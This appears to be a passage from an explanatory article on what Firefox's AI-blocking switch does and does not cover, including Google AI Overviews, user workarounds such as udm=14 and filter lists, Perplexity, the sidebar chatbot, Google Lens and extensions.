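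Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, cause the most trouble. In stef's thread, AmsRed complained that these answers still appeared at the top of most searches after they had blocked AI "every which way possible". Other users explained that Google adds the answers to its own page, so the switch has no effect on them. They suggested two ways to get rid of them:

- Add Google to Firefox as a custom search engine, with "udm=14" in the search address. Searches then open Google's Web tab, which normally has no AI answer.
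- Install the ad blocker uBlock Origin and add a filter list called HUGE AI Blocklist, which removes the answer from the page.

The person who suggested both preferred the custom search engine because it stops Google from generating the answer, while the filter only hides it. Another user reported that the search engine didn't work. The person who had posted it repeated the setup and it worked, but they noticed that a stray quotation mark in their original link could have caused the failure. Filters can also break when Google changes its pages. One user who tried to make their own filter found that the labels on the AI answers differed from one search to the next.

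Firefox's lack of control over Google doesn't fully answer AmsRed's complaint, since Firefox blocks many advertising companies' trackers by default without controlling those companies either. Mozilla could in principle maintain a list of AI answers to hide, but it would have to keep up with every change search engines made and decide what counts as AI on other people's pages. Mozilla also depends heavily on income from search, which Kontos mentions as a problem. That gives it a financial reason to leave results pages alone, though there is no evidence that this was the deciding factor.

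The switch doesn't remove search engines built around AI answers either. In the Mastodon thread about the launch, a user named miller replied to firefoxwebdevs with a sample policy for administrators that turns off generative AI in one entry and removes the AI search engine Perplexity in another. People who manage their own computer can remove a search engine in Settings > Search.

The sidebar chatbot doesn't fit this boundary neatly. An outside company controls it, just as Google controls its search page. AI controls still cover the chatbot because Firefox supplies the panel, the menu items and the ready-made prompts, which the switch can remove.

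By that reasoning, the controls should cover visual search too, since Firefox supplies the menu item and sends the image to Google's service for analysis. Mozilla seems to treat Google Lens as part of the user's chosen search engine, which is understandable because Lens is available only when that engine is Google. But a person who has blocked AI and then right-clicks a photograph will still see an option to send it to Google, and could easily think the switch has failed.

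The switch stops extensions from running models through Firefox, but not from contacting an AI company directly. To block an extension that does this, users have to remove it or turn it off in the Add-ons Manager.
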